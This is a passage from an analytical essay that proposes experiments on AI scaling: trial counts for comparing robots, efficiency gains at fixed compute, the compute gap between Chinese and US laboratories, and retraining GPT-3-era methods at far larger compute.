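The number of trials matters because good robots differ by small amounts. Suppose one robot succeeds 90% of the time and another 95%. The variance of a single trial is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success, so it is 0.09 for one robot and 0.0475 for the other. With n trials of each, the observed difference has a standard error of √(0.1375/n). At the usual 5% significance level, the observed difference has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to count as real. For an 80% chance of passing that test, the true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors:

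0.05 = 2.8 × √(0.1375/n)

This gives n ≈ 430 trials of each robot. The number rises quickly as robots get better:

| Success rates to tell apart | Trials needed of each robot |
|---|---|
| 60% and 80% | 80 |
| 90% and 95% | 430 |
| 99% and 99.5% | 4,700 |

With 40 trials per robot, the researchers could reliably distinguish a robot that succeeds 95% of the time only from one that succeeds about 73% of the time or less.

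The calculation assumes that trials are independent, but a robot that fails once in a dark kitchen will probably fail there again. If results in the same kitchen have a correlation of 0.1, ten trials there provide about as much information as five independent ones. The researchers would then need about 820 trials of each robot, spread over 82 kitchens. Testing both robots in the same kitchens would reduce that number.

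The 27-model design makes up for much of this, because every trial provides information about data, size and compute at once. To compare the smallest dataset with the largest, the researchers can pool the nine models trained on each. About 2,500 trials in total would then be enough to detect an average difference of five points. Testing whether a larger model needs less data would take about 10,000 trials, still fewer than the 15,000 that Lin and colleagues ran. Companies such as Dyna Robotics and Generalist AI already have enough recordings, and a university group could run a smaller version with public data.

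### Efficiency gains at fixed compute

Davidson asks AI companies to publish how much more efficient their methods become when training compute stays the same. Measuring the gain at several levels of compute would be even more useful. In his hypothetical example, a mixture-of-experts design is worth 1.1 times the compute at 10²⁰ FLOP but four times at 10²⁵. A company could train models with its newest method at 10²², 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP for about $11 million and compare the results with the previous year's scaling curve.

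These figures would bear mainly on attainability, because estimates of how fast the cost of transformative AI falls depend on them. If the gain was the same at every size, forecasters could keep treating algorithmic progress as one number that multiplies compute. If it grew with size, forecasts that treat algorithmic progress and compute as independent would be too optimistic about what happens when spending levels off.

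Only the companies can make this comparison for their secret methods, though they could publish the ratios without revealing how the methods work. An auditor would help, since a company raising money has a reason to report large gains. Outsiders can already test published methods, as Dwarkesh Podcast's study did with small models.

### Chinese laboratories as a natural experiment

Limits on chip exports have created something like an experiment in which skilled researchers have to work with much less compute. In the Hoover Institution's *America and China* (November 2026), Dan Wang estimates that the United States has about seven times as much compute as China and that its laboratories lead by six to nine months. *中国AI，或许正在重演丰田逆袭底特律的剧本* (Azhar and Petrovic, 2026), which reports on a visit to 14 Chinese laboratories, puts the difference in compute at eightfold and the lag at six to eight months.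 Epoch AI finds that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months on its capabilities index from 2023 to the end of 2025, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

Azhar and Petrovic calculate that scaling laws imply a lag of more than two years for Chinese laboratories, and conclude that these laboratories get four to seven times as much out of each unit of compute as expected. But the lag would be that long only if methods did not improve. If compute grows threefold a year, as the world's stock did in 2025, making up an eightfold deficit takes 23 months. If methods also become three times as efficient each year, and both countries can use them, it takes 11 months. Shared progress in methods therefore explains most of the difference between the calculated and actual lag, without any special Chinese efficiency. Methods do spread quickly. Azhar and Petrovic say that a memory-saving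 technique DeepSeek invented became standard across the Chinese industry within a year.

National totals are a crude measure of what goes into a model, since over half of China's AI compute serves users. Epoch AI's estimates for individual models show much larger differences in compute:

| Model | Country | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Epoch index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 139 |
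| Grok 3 | US | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 139 |
| Grok 4 | US | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147 |
| gpt-oss-120b | US | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 140 |
| GPT-5 | US | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | China | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 145 |

Kimi K2 Thinking scored only two points below Grok 4 with about 120 times less training compute. Epoch labels its compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative, but even a tenfold error would leave about a twelvefold gap in compute between Kimi K2 Thinking and Grok 4. On their own, these numbers would be strong evidence that compute matters less than forecasters assume.

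However, the Chinese totals leave out the compute used to train any stronger models that Chinese models learned from. A November report from the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) finds that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models". The committee is arguing for restrictions, so it has a reason to emphasise copying. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, reports that American agencies have accused six Chinese companies of this kind of copying, but that analysts don't think it is the only explanation for China's progress. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, also point to smuggled chips, training environments bought from American suppliers, espionage and returning staff. Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad, and those that do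 have a smaller disadvantage in compute than the national totals suggest.

US and Chinese AI companies differ in their spending as well as their chips. According to Brookings, Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as two leading Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu, combined.

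The lag itself is hard to measure. The blogger scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that companies release models in steps, so the estimate depends on whether a Chinese model is compared with the American one just above or just below it. scaling01 prefers to fit smooth curves to both countries' results.

The measured gap also depends on the choice of test. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, finds that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap for open models had been six to ten months. Yet *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in a British and American assessment, against an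 average of 76.2% for the top American models. Both results could be right, because scores on hard tasks can rise steeply within a few months. On general ability, Epoch AI found in May that the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January. That comparison isn't strictly between countries, although the leading Chinese models are mostly open.

Researchers could measure the effect of copying directly by training the same model twice with equal compute, once with a stronger model's answers in its training data and once without. At 10²³ FLOP, each run would cost about $100,000. If copying gave a model the equivalent of six months of progress, the Chinese results would be much less surprising.

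A change in policy could be even more informative. tilmanr and Schaeffer ask what the gap would look like if American companies slowed down. If Chinese progress also slowed, that would suggest it had depended on American models. If Chinese progress continued at the same pace with little growth in compute, Chinese laboratories must have been finding better methods themselves, which would count against forecasts that treat compute as the main driver of progress.

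### Giving an old method far more compute

Neither the Chinese results nor any of the tests above say whether the methods of 2020 would have been enough. The most direct way to investigate that is to train a model with those methods and far more compute than anyone had at the time. GPT-3 is an obvious starting point:

| Compute relative to GPT-3 | FLOP | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10²³ | $300,000 |
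| 10 | 3 × 10²⁴ | $3 million |
| 100 | 3 × 10²⁵ | $30 million |
| 1,000 | 3 × 10²⁶ | $300 million |

The researchers would train models using GPT-3's network design, training procedure and text filtering, and compare them with models trained using a modern method and the same amounts of compute. They should use only text written before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, because later web pages contain a lot of writing by newer models.

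They would also have to decide what counts as a 2020 method. At a thousand times GPT-3's compute, Kaplan's rule gives 27 trillion parameters and about 2 trillion tokens, while Chinchilla's gives 1.6 trillion parameters and 32 trillion tokens. Trying both rules in the smaller runs would show how much the choice matters.

The assumption that more compute is enough would become more plausible if the old method eventually matched the modern one on hard tasks, using the amount of compute extrapolated from smaller runs. It would become less plausible if the old method's loss kept falling but its scores on some tasks stayed at zero, while the modern method did those tasks with a fraction of the compute. Researchers should have each model attempt each task thousands of times so that they don't mistake slow progress for none. A model that fails 10,000 times in a row probably has a success rate below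 0.03%, so testing at this scale could reveal improvement long before the model became useful.

An AI company could afford the whole series, and a government institute could probably afford the runs up to $30 million. Universities could extend Gundlach and colleagues' small-scale comparison of transformers and LSTMs to 10²³ FLOP, about six orders of magnitude further. At Grok 4's training cost per FLOP, this would cost roughly $110,000 per method. The LSTM would cost more because it processes text one token at a time, which uses modern chips inefficiently.

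The curves that Gundlach and colleagues published imply that an LSTM trained with 10²³ FLOP should only match a transformer trained with about 1.5 × 10²⁰. If the LSTM did much better in a real run, the transformer's advantage doesn't grow with scale as they think, at least not that far. Researchers running this test would have to tune the LSTM carefully, because a poor design would exaggerate the transformer's lead. Gundlach and colleagues used an LSTM with one layer because it beat a two-layer version at both the smallest and the largest sizes they tried.

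Davidson estimates that AGI would take 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 methods, three billion times the compute of even the $300 million run. At today's prices, that would cost about ten thousand times the world's annual output, so no foreseeable experiment can settle whether more compute would be enough with those methods. Developers could prove that it is enough only for the methods of some later year, by building transformative AI with them.
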